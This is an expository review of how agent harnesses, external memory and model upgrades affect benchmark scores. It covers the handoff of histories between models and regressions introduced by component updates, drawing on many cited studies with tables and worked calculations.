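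The general change replaced a single instruction, which had told the agent to continue until it finished the task, with one telling it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. Nobody read the reports, but a short script replied by reminding the agent of its goal, suggesting that it reread the task description if necessary, and telling it to go on.

Rodionov also tried two harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3. The first kept the new instruction but had a script restart a game after the agent lost, instead of leaving that decision to the agent. The second, from an earlier project, also organized the agent's records by level and attempt and required it to keep a written account of how the game worked. Neither supplied rules or solutions that the general agent lacked. The table shows scores on ARC-AGI-3, which reward both finishing levels and using few actions. Effort is a setting for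 how much the model reasons, and GPT-5.6-sol is the newer model.

| Model and effort | General agent | With stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialized harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

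Telling the agent to stop and report helped in every row, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Rodionov developed this instruction on the puzzle games, but it also raised seven of eight average scores in the mazes, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, its effect ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 1.5, the latter with the newer model at maximum effort. The scripted restarts closed between a third and three-fifths of the remaining gap to the specialized harness.

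Giving the agent practice was riskier. Seven tutorial mazes before each test maze lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 2.4 to 8.5 points in every comparison. For the newer model, the tutorials raised scores by more than 2 points at extra high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort. The newer model was not better at everything, since it scored about 3 points lower than GPT-5.5 in the mazes at extra high effort without tutorials.

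At extra high effort on ARC-AGI-3, the specialized harness raised GPT-5.5's score to 71.1, almost exactly what the newer model scored in the general harness. GPT-5.5 used about four times as many tokens to get there, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens. The newer model in the specialized harness scored 92.2. The specialized harness added 20.7 points to the old model and 21.4 to the new one, so the interaction was only 0.8 points. The two upgrades worked almost independently here, unlike the Nebius model and OpenHands.

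The harness may have helped partly by making the models do more work. Token use and score both rose from left to right in every row of the table, and Rodionov did not compare the agents at equal cost. An agent that reaches more levels also has more work to do, so higher token use can be a result of success as well as a cause.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

Larger comparisons include dozens of models and harnesses, but few test every combination. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public project to run many agents under common conditions, began in 2025 with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the data had grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Most combinations are still missing, and each benchmark has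 only two or three harnesses.

A much larger evaluation, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, September 2026), ran eight models three times each on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The roughly 300,000 runs cost more than $300,000 in computing. Every model ran in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

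That ratio depends on which models and harnesses were tested. The eight models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were serious products or research tools. Including a worse harness would have lowered the ratio, and leaving out the small models might have lowered it too. The company harnesses ran only their own company's models, so GPT-5.4 was never tested in Claude Code.

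Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated the contributions statistically, using public results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The method assumes that

log-odds of success = average + model + harness + pairing − task difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The pairing term is what remains after accounting for the separate effects of the model and the harness, so it includes both interaction between the two and luck. Bulut then calculated how much of the variation in agents' ability came from each term. Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation directly from scores on medical tasks. They ran every combination of five models and five harnesses three times, which allowed them to separate luck from interaction.

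| Data | Model | Harness | Pairing | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% | in pairing |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% | in pairing |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% | in pairing |
| Medical tasks, 8,025 runs | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. When a model scores well but has run in only one harness, we can't tell whether the model or the harness is responsible. The second row covers only models and harnesses that appear in several combinations, but there are so few of these that the harness's share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Terminal-Bench has many more shared combinations and gives a firmer estimate. The people who submitted these agents also chose which models and harnesses to combine, so poor combinations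 may be missing from the data.

Bulut tested the method by predicting the scores of model and harness combinations left out of the calculation. Each model and harness had appeared in other runs. On SWE-bench, the predictions were wrong by 7.4 points on average. Using the model's average score in other harnesses gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the harness did not help. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the harness reduced the error from 4.9 to 4.1 points.

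Averages can hide large differences in how well particular models and harnesses work together. In the SWE-bench data, one company's agent solved 53 percent of issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's best result. With GPT-4o it solved only 26 percent, while two other harnesses solved 38 to 39 percent with the same model. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed a rival harness by 8 to 9 points with one model but led by 14 with another. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found that the better harness for a single model can depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's own harness than in a neutral one on 61 tasks in software projects, but 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest tasks, so the two differences nearly cancel out in the average.

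Hardy and colleagues could not determine from the pooled *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* data whether models or harnesses varied more. This reflects the small number of harnesses per benchmark more than any conflict with the other results. They did find an 84 percent probability that harnesses differ more than models in which particular tasks they help with. This fits Hao and colleagues' comparison, in which changing the harness affected which issues were solved as well as how many.

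### Whether better models make harness work redundant

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools, harnesses and further training for particular uses. It converted each published improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training computation that would have improved benchmark results by the same amount. For most techniques this was more than fivefold, and for some more than twentyfold. Further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run.

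The broad claim held up for the next generation of models. A study cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to elicit its best performance and 62.2 percent with a lot. However, the specific factors are a poor guide to 2026 because new models already include much of what a user could once add. Developers now train them to reason step by step and to use tools.

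Results on SWE-bench Verified support the view that harness work is becoming redundant. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published results for several models. GPT-4o's scores range from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on the harness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6 to 53.6 percent. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2 to 77.6 percent. The smaller room for differences at higher scores does not fully explain this narrowing. The odds of success in the best harness were about 2.1 times those in the worst for GPT-4o and 2.3 times for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 1.3 times for the Opus models. The minimal mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8 percent with Opus 4.5, less than a point below the best result. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in a single harness raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 percent.

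These figures come from different teams, and the survey lists only three harnesses for the Opus models. The harness appears to make more difference on harder tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. The narrow range on SWE-bench Verified may therefore show that its issues have become easy for strong models, rather than that these models no longer benefit from a better harness.

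Starace tested whether stronger models depend less on the harness, after publicly registering the prediction that they would. The experiment ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions for general assistants. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of three Anthropic models, and 10 points for the mid-range Sonnet 4.6. Excluding runs affected by a software bug widened the gaps to 28 and 22 points. The prediction failed, but the experiment is weak evidence that stronger models depend more on the harness. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points, and one harness had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the differences.

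The choice of harness also affects how much it costs to reach a given score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which two harnesses differed by 5.7 points in score but 65-fold in input tokens. Liu and Han found cost differences between harnesses ranging from under 10 percent to a factor of three or four, depending on the model. Harness work will therefore remain useful to anyone who pays for tokens, even as models improve.

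Rodionov's results allow either reading, depending on how one measures the benefit. The specialized harness added 25.6 points to GPT-5.5 at high effort but only 8.3 to GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, so its value seems to be fading. As a share of the points each model was missing from a score of 100, however, the gain rose from 35 to 79 percent. An owner who cares about the average score will have less and less reason to work on the harness, but one who needs almost every attempt to succeed may have more.

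The evidence favors upgrading the model first if a clearly stronger one is available and the task is ordinary programming. The harness may also need changes afterward, since a new model may respond differently to the old model's tutorials or stored memory. Some harness work stays useful after an upgrade. A developer who had built the specialized ARC-AGI-3 harness for GPT-5.5 would have had roughly the next model's score before that model arrived, and would still have gained another 21 points by switching to it.

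## Adding memory and carrying it to a new model

A model's weights do not change while an agent works, so the agent can learn from one task to the next only if it keeps a record in external memory. This memory is also a practical test of Bostrom's idea of digital minds that swap data files, because an owner who installs a new model usually wants to keep what the agent learned with the old one.

### How an agent stores and finds its notes

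Memory is made from the records of finished tasks, which the harness can store whole or have a model condense. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared four forms of memory for coding agents. A trajectory keeps every command and its output. A workflow keeps only the steps worth reusing. A summary describes the task and explains why the attempt succeeded or failed. An insight gives a general lesson without file names or other details, such as advice to write a few quick tests before submitting a small fix.

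To find the right notes later, the harness uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The harness stores one list with each note, computes another for the new task, and compares them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a, treated as an arrow. The similarity is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. Kim and colleagues' harness copied the three best matches into the instructions given to the model before it starts.

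Memory differs from a longer context window because the store of notes can be far larger than the window. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant-booking agent that had 951 notes after three rounds of work. The harness retrieved three at a time. A longer window would hold more notes, but the system would still have to write and choose them, and the window's contents are lost after the session unless the harness saves them. Adding RAM does nothing for an agent that keeps no notes, much as it did little for chess engines that already had enough.

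### What memory adds

Du and colleagues tested their system, Living-Harness, on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. After each task, an evaluator scores the result, and a fixed update process turns any failure into two kinds of entry. The first is a memory note that records the situation, what went wrong and how to recover. The second adds the missing step to a state graph, which maps the steps of each customer service procedure. In one case, an agent using an older method kept concluding that it should transfer the customer to a human but never used the transfer tool. Living-Harness stored the missing step, and in the next round the agent made the transfer on the first attempt.

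| Version (all using GPT-5.2) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 83.09% |
| Without the state graph | 79.50% |
| Without memory notes | 77.34% |
| With a generic update procedure | 73.38% |
| Reflexion (retries only) | 73.02% |

GPT-5.2 alone completed 57.39 percent, but much of the improvement over that comes from retries. Living-Harness and Reflexion, the older method in which the agent criticizes its failed attempt and tries again, both allow up to three attempts per task. If Reflexion stands in for a version of Living-Harness with neither store, the notes alone add about 6.5 points and the graph alone adds 4.3. Together they add 10.1, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, so the two components work almost independently.

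The update procedure mattered more than either store. With a generic update procedure, the agent still had both stores but did hardly better than with retries alone. Deciding what goes into memory is therefore a much larger part of the upgrade than adding the memory itself.

These scores may overstate how much memory would help on new tasks. The rounds seem to repeat the same tasks, so a note from one round could help with the same task in the next. Du and colleagues leave tests on held-out types of task to future work.

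Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each agent only notes from other benchmarks, and the gains were smaller. Across six coding benchmarks, GPT-5-mini's average success rate in three attempts was 52.3 percent without notes, 53.4 percent with trajectories, and 56.0 percent with insights. The useful notes mostly concerned working habits, such as inspecting the files first and checking the result. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5 percent of the benefit. Trajectories also did harm. One agent copied a command from an old record, and it failed because the installed version of a software library no longer supported one of the command's settings.

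### How memory copies mistakes

A stored mistake can do more damage than a stored detail, because the agent may repeat the mistake and store it again. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small initial memory and varied what each could add to it. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

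| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was clear in only two of the three cases. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following": the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right. The driving agent performed better when they replaced the outputs in its memory with correct ones, and the gap widened over time for the version that stored everything.

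A larger memory did not give better results. The hospital agent that stored every attempt ended with 2,411 records. When it stored only correct attempts and regularly deleted records that were rarely used or had not helped, it ended with 248 records and scored 42.9. But this required knowing the correct answers, which an agent in real use usually doesn't have. When a language model judged which records had helped, deletion lowered the network agent's score from 60.7 to 53.1.

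Agents that store general rules instead of records can still carry errors forward. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule, the harness records what the agent did, and the model later derives the same rule from that record. In the paper's experiments, agents went through ten rounds of household, shopping and science tasks in text-based simulations. On held-out tasks, averaged over three models and the three task types, agents that kept raw records completed 53.5 percent and agents that kept rules completed 49.0 percent. Agents that kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for each task and then discarded the guidance completed 59.9 percent.

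Storing guidance hurt the weakest model most. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7 percent of the household tasks when it discarded its guidance, 26.7 percent when it stored it, and 29.3 percent with no memory. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the same difference between discarding and storing was only 3.3 points. The experiments show that stored rules can hurt performance, but the evidence that errors reproduce themselves in this way comes from associations between earlier and later rules.

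Kim and colleagues found that general lessons work better than raw records, which seems to conflict with this. But their agents received notes written once, in advance, about other kinds of task, so no note could affect the records used to write later notes. A self-improving agent relies on that feedback loop, which also makes memory hard to remove completely, because deleting a bad rule leaves behind the records and newer rules it influenced.

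### One model's history, another model's work

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested what happens when an agent's history stays and its model changes. The agents worked through sequences of connected tasks, one per session:

- Shopping: buy six compatible products, one at a time, from a shared budget (150 sequences).
- Travel: extend a group trip by one traveler at a time, whose wishes refer to the others' plans, such as joining someone for dinner (270 sequences).
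- Web search: answer a series of questions that build up to a hard one (221 sequences).

The model changed after a quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions. The new model received the earlier history in its context window, with no retrieval. The history came either raw, with its reasoning removed, or as a summary of each session written by Qwen3.5-27B. Scores are the percentage of remaining sessions completed. In the rows marked "its own", the same model had also done the earlier sessions.

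| Model at work | History | Shopping | Travel | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Its own | 62.1 | 51.8 | 15.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B's, raw | 28.7 | 28.5 | 13.8 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B's, no reasoning | 35.9 | 26.2 | 13.7 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B's, summarized | 37.0 | 37.9 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Its own | 62.4 | 57.8 | 29.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B's, raw | 47.6 | 44.4 | 23.8 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B's, no reasoning | 46.3 | 41.7 | 26.5 |
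| | Qwen3.5-4B's, summarized | 51.0 | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Its own | 12.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B's, raw | 47.5 | 26.1 | 12.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B's, no reasoning | 17.3 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B's, summarized | 10.7 | 21.7 | 11.7 |

Upgrading from Qwen3.5-4B to a stronger model improved every score, but by less than the stronger model's own results would suggest. With the smaller model's raw history, Qwen3.5-27B achieved an average of 37 percent of the possible gain across the three kinds of task, and DeepSeek achieved 70 percent. Summarizing the history raised these shares to 57 and 84 percent.

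The two Qwen models were also tested with each other's histories. In shopping, the smaller model scores 12.9 with its own history. Switching only the model to the larger one adds 15.8 points, switching only the history adds 34.6, and switching both adds 49.2, close to the sum of the separate gains. In shopping, therefore, which model had done the earlier sessions mattered more than which did the remaining ones. In travel planning, the separate gains are 14.1 and 11.7 points, but switching both adds 37.4, well above their sum of 25.8.

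Earlier mistakes explain much of this loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. A badly chosen first product limits what can go with it, whichever model chooses the rest. Choi and colleagues therefore also compared only the cases where both models had succeeded and failed in exactly the same earlier sessions. In shopping, Qwen3.5-27B still lost 14.5 points by inheriting the smaller model's history, compared with 33.4 across all cases. For DeepSeek in travel planning, the loss fell from 13.4 points to 0.6.

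The stronger model also picked up the weaker one's habits. Choi and colleagues measured this for each habit as

shift = (behavior with inherited history − own usual behavior) / (other model's usual behavior − own usual behavior)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model fully adopted the other model's behavior. With their own histories, Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2 words per product search and Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8. With the smaller model's history, the larger model's searches shrank to about 4.5 words, a shift of 0.85. The larger model also mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the smaller one did (a shift of 0.99). With the larger model's history, the smaller model's searches grew to about 7.9 words.

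Summaries weakened the habits, cutting the larger model's shift in search length to 0.46, but they also removed good examples. In shopping, the small model scored 47.5 with the large model's raw history and only 10.7 with a summary of it. A history provides both facts and a demonstration, and an owner may want to pass on only the facts. When the model changed three times in a sequence, Choi and colleagues summarized only the weaker model's sessions, and only when handing over to the stronger model. This beat passing on the raw history in all 16 combinations of models, task and starting order they tried. To use the method, a harness has to record which model wrote what.

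Each result comes from a single run, and the link between habits and scores is a correlation. A weaker model's history also does not always lower scores. On a set of physics problems, DeepSeek scored 52.7 with Qwen3.5-4B's history and 44.9 with its own. With its own history, it more often reached the output length limit before finishing an answer.

### Starting over with the work half done

Unlike Choi and colleagues' agents, whose later tasks depended on the history, a coding agent can discard it because the work is in the files. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through issues from SWE-bench Verified, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial models in one minimal harness. The table shows issues solved and the average cost per issue, including the weaker model's share, when a stronger model took over.

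| What the stronger model received | Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No switch (weaker model only) | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Full history and edited files | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Weaker model's summary and edited files | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Nothing (fresh start) | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

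For both pairs, the stronger model did best when it started from scratch. Opus 4.7 even cost less starting over than continuing from the full history, because a long history makes every later step more expensive. Removing the history but keeping the files also helped, especially with the OpenAI models. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, keeping the full history helped. Haiku 4.5 solved 65.6 percent of issues with Opus's history and 60.9 percent with only Opus's edited files.

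How much the inherited history hurts depends on the task. In a web research test, where evidence accumulates during the search, the stronger OpenAI model recovered 96 percent of its advantage over the weaker one when given the weaker model's full history, compared with 36 percent on the coding issues. Starting fresh was still slightly better and cheaper for web research.

Users of Kiro, Codex and Claude Code can already switch models during a session, but Ganz and colleagues measured the effects of switching on benchmarks, not on those users' work. Choi and colleagues also used benchmark tasks, and Du and colleagues used simulated customers. It is therefore unknown how often the old model's history makes an upgrade in a deployed product work less well.

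### Whether a common format is enough

Plain text notes largely meet Bostrom's requirement of a standardized format, and they can be moved to a new model without training. Memory can instead be stored as numbers inside a network, as in *RPMem* (2026), where moving the memory system to a new model involved a training pass of 10,377 updates.

Du and colleagues froze the notes and state graph that GPT-5.2 had built and gave them to four other models, which handled simulated bookings of restaurants, hotels, trains, attractions and taxis. All 20 scores rose, by 3 to 45 points. The largest gains were in taxi bookings, where three of the models had completed none before. Gemini 3 Pro was better than GPT-5.2 at these bookings without any memory, yet GPT-5.2's notes raised its restaurant score from 47.8 to 66.1. A weaker model's memory can therefore help a stronger one when it consists of specific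 remedies tied to an evaluator's feedback, instead of a full record of how the weaker model worked. However, GPT-5.2 may have written some of the notes while working on the same test tasks.

Improvement over having no memory does not show that the notes are worth as much to the new model as its own would be. Kim and colleagues compared all three conditions on three coding benchmarks, with these average success rates:

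| Model at work | No notes | Another model's notes | Its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 (from DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8 (from Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (from GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (from GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

Another model's notes always helped on average, but GPT-5-mini got only about a tenth of the usual benefit from DeepSeek's notes and just under half from Qwen3-Coder's. Qwen3-Coder, the weakest of the three without notes, did no worse with GPT-5-mini's notes than with its own. The differences are small, but *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) reports a similar pattern for questions about images. A model with 8 billion weights did better with other models' memories than with its own, while larger models did about as well or slightly worse. *MemCollab* (2026) also finds that borrowed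 memory can be worse than a model's own, but that a memory built for several models can be better than either.

Text also leaves out whatever its author never thought to write down. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a study of robot control, notes written by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra helped weaker models across 26 tasks. But GPT-6-Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so it never wrote this down, and the other models did not learn to do it. Raw histories, by contrast, pass on habits that nobody chose to share. An owner changing models can find out which problem matters more by running the new model on the same tasks with the old notes, with no notes, and with notes it has written itself.

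## What breaks when one component is updated

A new component can outperform the old one on its own benchmark and still make the whole system worse. Suppose a temperature sensor reads 2 degrees too high, and the program that uses its readings has learned to subtract 2. Replacing only the sensor with an accurate one would make the program's results 2 degrees too low. Replacing only the program with one that makes no correction would make the results 2 degrees too high. Replacing both would make the results accurate, but they were accurate before either change.

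### Components that depend on each other's errors

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes the same problem in learned systems. A model that takes a badly calibrated number from another system as input learns to compensate for the bias, and may do worse once someone corrects the number. When several models are chained so that each corrects the output of the one before, the result can be an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system less accurate.

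Learned components also depend on each other through shared inputs. In a model that predicts something from 50 measurements, the best weight for each measurement depends on the other 49, so changing one may change the best weights for all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extend it to training settings and the choice of data. They don't measure the effect, and the principle is too strong for systems designed to avoid the problem. Morrison and colleagues, for example, replaced the programming expert in their network with almost no effect on its other skills.

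Even components that exchange no information can depend on each other. Suppose models A, B and C vote on each answer. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If C is replaced with a model that is right 85 percent of the time but errs only on cases that A also gets wrong, the majority is right only 84 percent of the time, because A and C are wrong together more often and outvote B when they are.

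Developers may not know what depends on a component. Other teams can start using its output without telling anyone, so an improvement may break software that nobody thought to test. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the old version until its users have tested the new one. Someone then has to maintain both versions, and the frozen one goes out of date.

### Correcting an image captioner by hand

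*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports an early direct test on a system that captions photographs. The system has three learned components. A detector lists words for what is in the image. A simple language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best.

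Nobody had built better versions of these components, so the researchers paid people online to imitate them. For example, workers simulated a better detector by removing wrong words from the detector's list and adding missing ones. The system then continued from the corrected list, and workers rated the final caption. The table shows the results for 1,000 images.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
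|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The complete test cost $1,850, so developers can use this method to decide which component to upgrade before paying to build the upgrade.

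Correcting only the activities, the verbs on the detector's list, slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions. The drop was small enough that it could be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can do harm. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Workers corrected the list, but the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. The new caption was worse than the original, even though a benchmark for the detector alone would have counted the correction as an improvement.

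Nushi and colleagues emphasize how entangled the components are, but on average the gains from correcting each one nearly add up. Correcting the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while correcting all of them together gained 29.1. Harm to some captions may cancel out extra gains on others in this average. The corrections also simulate components that make almost no mistakes, so these gains are roughly the most that upgrades could achieve. A real upgrade would remove some errors and introduce new ones, to which the later components would not have adapted.

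### Users who know the old version's mistakes

People adapt to a system's errors too. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to the hospital. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make worse decisions about them.

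An experiment tested the effect with an online game in which players had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective. They could accept an AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting its answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn when the AI was wrong, for instance on blue squares. A player who always knew when it was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

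Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some players, the new version made only some of the old mistakes, such as those on small blue squares, and their results improved. For others, the update introduced mistakes on objects that the old version had handled correctly. These players did worse than players whose AI had not changed, because they had to relearn the AI's weaknesses.

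In the worst case, all the new version's mistakes fall on objects where the player has learned to trust the AI, and the player doesn't adjust. The player still accepts 80 of every 100 answers, but now 65 earn 4 cents each and 15 lose 16 cents each, so average earnings fall from 3.2 cents to 0.2 cents per object. In the experiment, players did adjust, and their results stabilized. The game made mistakes expensive and gave players no way to learn the task itself, so the effect may be smaller where users can check answers easily.

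Developers can train a new version to avoid new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ (lambda) makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct predictions without copying its mistakes. In tests on predicting reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, developers could avoid some of the new mistakes with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them reduced accuracy more.

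### Counting regressions

The regression rate is the share of all cases that go from right to wrong in an update. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, with 4 percent of cases newly wrong and 9 percent newly right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 76% | 4% |
| **Old version wrong** | 9% | 11% |

If a system is right on 80 percent of cases, and an update makes 4 percent of all cases newly wrong and 9 percent newly right, the new accuracy is 80 − 4 + 9 = 85 percent and the regression rate is 4 percent. The regression rate cannot be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone. The same rise from 80 to 85 percent could come with no regressions, if 5 percent of cases are newly right, or with regressions on as many as 15 percent of cases, if 20 percent are newly right.

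Some researchers divide by only the cases that the old version got right, which gives 4/80, or 5 percent. This rate matters more to someone whose routine relies on what the old version did well. If a routine depends on 20 cases that the old version always got right, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking, the routine has only a 36 percent chance of still working after the update.

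Bansal and colleagues score an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, so an update that keeps 95 percent of them scores 95 percent. They trained old versions on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000, without an extra penalty for errors the old version hadn't made. Every new version was better overall but kept only 40 to 76 percent of the old one's correct answers.

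### Regressions in recent model updates

Search engineers use language models as relevance judges to grade how well a passage answers a query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the judges' instructions fixed and changed only the model. The judges graded passages from 0 to 3, and a grade was correct only if it matched a human's exactly. With a prompt called UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers each question on a fixed list, and these ratings determine the grade. The table gives accuracy on two sets of queries, and regressions as a percentage of all cases in both sets.

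| Update | Prompt | Accuracy, 2019 queries | Accuracy, 2020 queries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 42.7 → 47.6 | 44.2 → 53.3 | 4.8 |
| | EXAM | 44.8 → 52.2 | 52.9 → 54.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 55.8 → 35.6 | 60.3 → 38.7 | 28.0 |
| | EXAM | 39.0 → 45.1 | 50.4 → 51.4 | 11.5 |

The EXAM prompt was riskier than UMBRELA for the Gemini update but safer for the GPT update, so neither prompt reliably protects a system against regressions. Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. For example, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash with UMBRELA produced regressions in only 2.3 percent of cases.

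These rates are consistent only as shares of all cases, although Yu and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of the old model's correct grades. For example, updating from Llama 3 to 3.1 made 6.7 percent of grades newly wrong, and switching back made 21.8 percent newly wrong. The difference of 15.1 points fits the accuracy gains of 13 and 17 points on the two sets. Since the rates are shares of all cases, the GPT update broke almost half of GPT-4o Mini's correct UMBRELA grades. The Llama figures also show that undoing a successful update loses everything the new version had newly got right.

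To find causes, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini models. With UMBRELA, the newer model's most common error was giving too much weight to a single detail (31 percent of regressions). With EXAM, it was giving a marginally relevant passage a zero (33 percent), and in another 18 percent the model's reasoning was sound but its final score contradicted that reasoning. A manual check of 50 cases supported these diagnoses. But the diagnosing model was given the correct grade, so it could easily find fault with any reasoning that led to a different grade.

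Some regressions may also be random. Average accuracy hardly changed when the researchers ran the Gemini models three times on the 2019 queries, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. In Liu and Han's coding tests, repeating a run changed many outcomes.

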